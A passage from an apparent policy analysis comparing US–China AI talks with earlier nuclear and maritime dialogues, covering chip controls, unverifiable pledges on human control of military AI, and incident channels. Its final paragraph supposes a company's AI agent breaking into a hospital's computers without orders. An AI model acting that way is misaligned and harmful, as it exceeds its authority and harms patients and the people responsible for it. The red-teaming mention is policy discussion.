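| Official talks come late | Decades of invitations led to two isolated sessions | Contradicted |
| A dispute over US policy becomes the main obstacle | Missile defense, with chip controls in its place for AI | Supported, mainly by the 2024 talks |
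| Early results are declarations without verification | The leaders' repeated sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won | Supported |
| Quarrels over Taiwan or sanctions interrupt talks | China's suspensions in 2008 and 2024, and the postponed Beijing meeting of 2018 | Untested |
| Experts agree sooner than leaders | Chinese experts favored official talks that Party leaders rejected | Supported |

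These predictions are easier to make in hindsight, so the three successes count for less than they would if someone had published the list in 2019.

### Why official AI talks began early

American and Chinese scientists began private nuclear talks in 1988, and the two defense ministries held their first nuclear seminar 20 years later, in 2008. The Brookings–Tsinghua AI dialogue was less than five years old when officials met in Geneva. That interval is much shorter than 20 years, but similar to the four years between the start of the Pentagon-funded nuclear series in 2004 and the seminar.

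The follow-up to the first session is a better comparison. After the 2008 nuclear seminar, the next bilateral round came 15 years later. On AI, officials met again after 28 months, and presidents discussed the subject at four summits. But the governments have not yet kept a series of AI talks going through a serious quarrel, which is the standard set at the start for official talks.

Several differences probably made Beijing more willing to talk about AI:

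- **Less to hide at the first meeting.** Officials could discuss AI risks without anyone expecting China to reveal a secret total, whereas Chinese experts thought official nuclear talks would begin with questions about warheads.
- **Something to ask for.** China wanted relief from US technology limits, and Geneva gave its diplomats a place to press for it.
- **A danger from outsiders.** Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to use advanced models. China also accepted official talks on protecting nuclear materials from theft, even while it refused to discuss its arsenal.
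- **Growing Chinese work on extreme risks.** Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, cites tests by the Shanghai AI Lab. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's. This helps explain 2026 better than 2024.

The state of US–China relations best explains the dates of the talks. The Geneva meeting grew out of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi, when the governments were repairing relations and also held their round of nuclear consultations. Trump and Xi promised both AI and nuclear dialogues as relations improved in 2026. AI talks started early partly by luck, because AI became urgent when both governments wanted something to announce.

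The nuclear security talks may therefore be a better guide to the 2026 AI dialogue than the failed attempts to discuss China's arsenal. The security talks also began relatively easily and produced practical work before rivalry disrupted them.

### Chip controls in the place of missile defense

Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, wrote after Geneva that official dialogue tended to stall over US technology restrictions and sanctions. In their view, Washington was seeking dialogue while suppressing China's technology industry, which made China much less willing to cooperate. Their argument closely resembles the Chinese complaint that Washington asked for strategic stability while building missile defenses.

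In 2026 the dispute has done less damage. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. The two presidents still met for an hour, and both made upbeat remarks (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). No one has reported that China made looser controls a condition of the new dialogue.

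Chip controls are also easier to adjust than missile defense. Washington would not limit its interceptors because North Korea could keep building missiles, but it can license one type of chip and refuse another. Bessent said after the summit that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 but was ordering few because it was developing its own chips, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, American chips may become less useful in bargaining as Chinese chips improve.

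Singer rejects any trade of "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI dialogue. Kimmel thinks the controls should stay in the economic channels where the governments already discuss them. Keeping the two subjects apart became harder in September, when the governments discussed AI in those same channels. The September talks avoided the mismatch at Geneva because senior economic officials led both delegations. But the published accounts do not name any technical experts, who were too few at Geneva, so the governments may have fixed the mismatch by leaving them out.

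### Pledges that nobody can check

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during one interview:

1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
2. AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
3. Neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are very different promises. If a ship's defenses detected a missile ten seconds away and fired automatically, that would break the first promise but probably not the third. A commander who approved an operation and then let AI choose every target would keep the third promise, although many people would say that a machine was making the important decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

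Even precise wording would be hard to verify. An inspector who examined a weapon after an attack might not be able to tell whether a person had considered the decision or just pressed a button when the software recommended the attack. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has the same weakness, although it covers a narrower decision.

Kimmel draws a warning from a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, in which Xi and Obama pledged that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. "Human involvement" creates a similar problem, since each government can claim it but cannot check the other's claim.

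MacCarthy and Schonander are less troubled by this. They point out that neither country made its 2024 policy conditional on the other's, and that the negotiations concerned the timing and setting of the announcement. A country that wants to keep humans in charge for its own reasons can do so without inspecting its rival. That makes the statement more believable, but also means it may have changed very little.

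### Why interruptions remain untested

China has not publicly canceled an AI meeting over Taiwan or sanctions. It suspended the nuclear consultations in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Xi joined Biden's statement on AI and nuclear weapons. This is modest evidence that the two governments can keep discussing AI during a dispute, although it is much easier for leaders to issue one statement than for officials to maintain a series of meetings.

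There were also few AI talks to interrupt. The two-year gap after Geneva included a change of administration in Washington, and the reason for the gap is unclear. Since talks resumed, both presidents have been trying to improve relations. A large arms sale to Taiwan would be a proper test of whether disputes interrupt AI talks. The end of the trade truce, which Ng reports will last until January 10, 2027, might be another.

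A shared interest did not keep China from suspending other talks, on climate change as well as military matters, after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. During the balloon incident of early 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on an emergency line, and the PLA did not connect him. Calls could also go unanswered during an AI incident that embarrassed Beijing.

At the September summit, the two sides tried to address part of this problem. According to Xinhua's text, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Like the AI channel, the memorandum had been promised but did not yet exist.

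### Where experts were ahead

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams took up human control of nuclear weapons months before the leaders did, and experts also took up AI incidents first. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both called in May 2026 for ways to communicate about AI incidents. The presidents agreed to a channel for this in September.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, wants to go further. He wants other nuclear powers to join the 2024 statement, and he wants more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would rather have Washington and Beijing agree on red lines. The leaders had not announced any red lines by early December.

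Experts may reach agreement early partly because people who think cooperation is hopeless rarely spend years at these meetings. They also agree more readily on what to discuss than on limits. Cai supports exchanges on incidents and model testing but says China would not accept being brought into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The order of events fits the prediction, but it does not show that the experts' work caused the leaders' decisions.

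### How much to ask for

Some Americans hope the dialogue will restrict what each country builds. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the governments could set red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for the next phase.

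The nuclear record gives a reason to doubt McGuire's approach. Beijing would not accept an agreement that confirmed its inferiority in warheads, and it would probably see limits that fell more heavily on Chinese AI the same way. Kimmel thinks China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and predicts that it will do the same in AI. The evidence for a race to nuclear parity is weak, but his prediction about AI may still be right. Chinese developers claim to be only months behind, so Beijing has reason to catch up before it discusses limits.

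Singer hopes for more from the exchange itself, and wants specialists to compare how they test models for extreme risks. This would include how they organize "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would exclude specialist biological knowledge and the prompts that extract dangerous information. Such an exchange seems achievable, because both countries would benefit from better tests and neither would have to reveal its chips.

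*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts the case for talks but advises the United States not to sign anything binding. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and other navies planned around its limits until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built the ships it wanted. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street argues that cheating on an AI agreement would be even harder to detect, because AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage to measure.

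These cases are a good argument against limits that nobody can verify. They are weaker evidence against all signed agreements, because the biological weapons ban had no inspections, while the INF Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors check that missiles were gone. R Street's advice also has a drawback that its examples do not show. The nuclear dialogue continued for years without commitments, and Chinese participants eventually used its success as a reason to avoid official talks. For now, the governments are following R Street's advice, since they have not announced any binding limit on AI.

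### Incidents at sea as another precedent

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) as their model. The two defense ministries signed it in 1998 so that their officers could meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air. It does not limit either navy. Godek and Elmgren conclude that US–China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical value in them.

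Their proposed AI dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange information about risks, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review them afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee separate military and civilian subgroups, which would include technical officials and people from industry. The proposal covers much of what the September announcement left out.

The maritime precedent fits the AI record better than the nuclear one does because it involved official talks from the beginning and concerned accidents that both countries wanted to avoid. But the maritime talks did not prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane from colliding in 2001, and China canceled MMCA meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The precedent is therefore still a reason to expect interruptions in AI talks.

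AI incidents can also be harder to recognize than ship collisions, which both navies know about at once. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital might see only an intrusion, and the company might be the only one that knew its agent had acted without orders. The incident channel would help only if the company told Beijing, Beijing told Washington, and Washington believed the explanation. An agreed rule about which incidents to report would make Beijing more likely to tell Washington. Before believing the explanation, American officials would probably want to see the agent's logs, which might also reveal how the company had built the agent.
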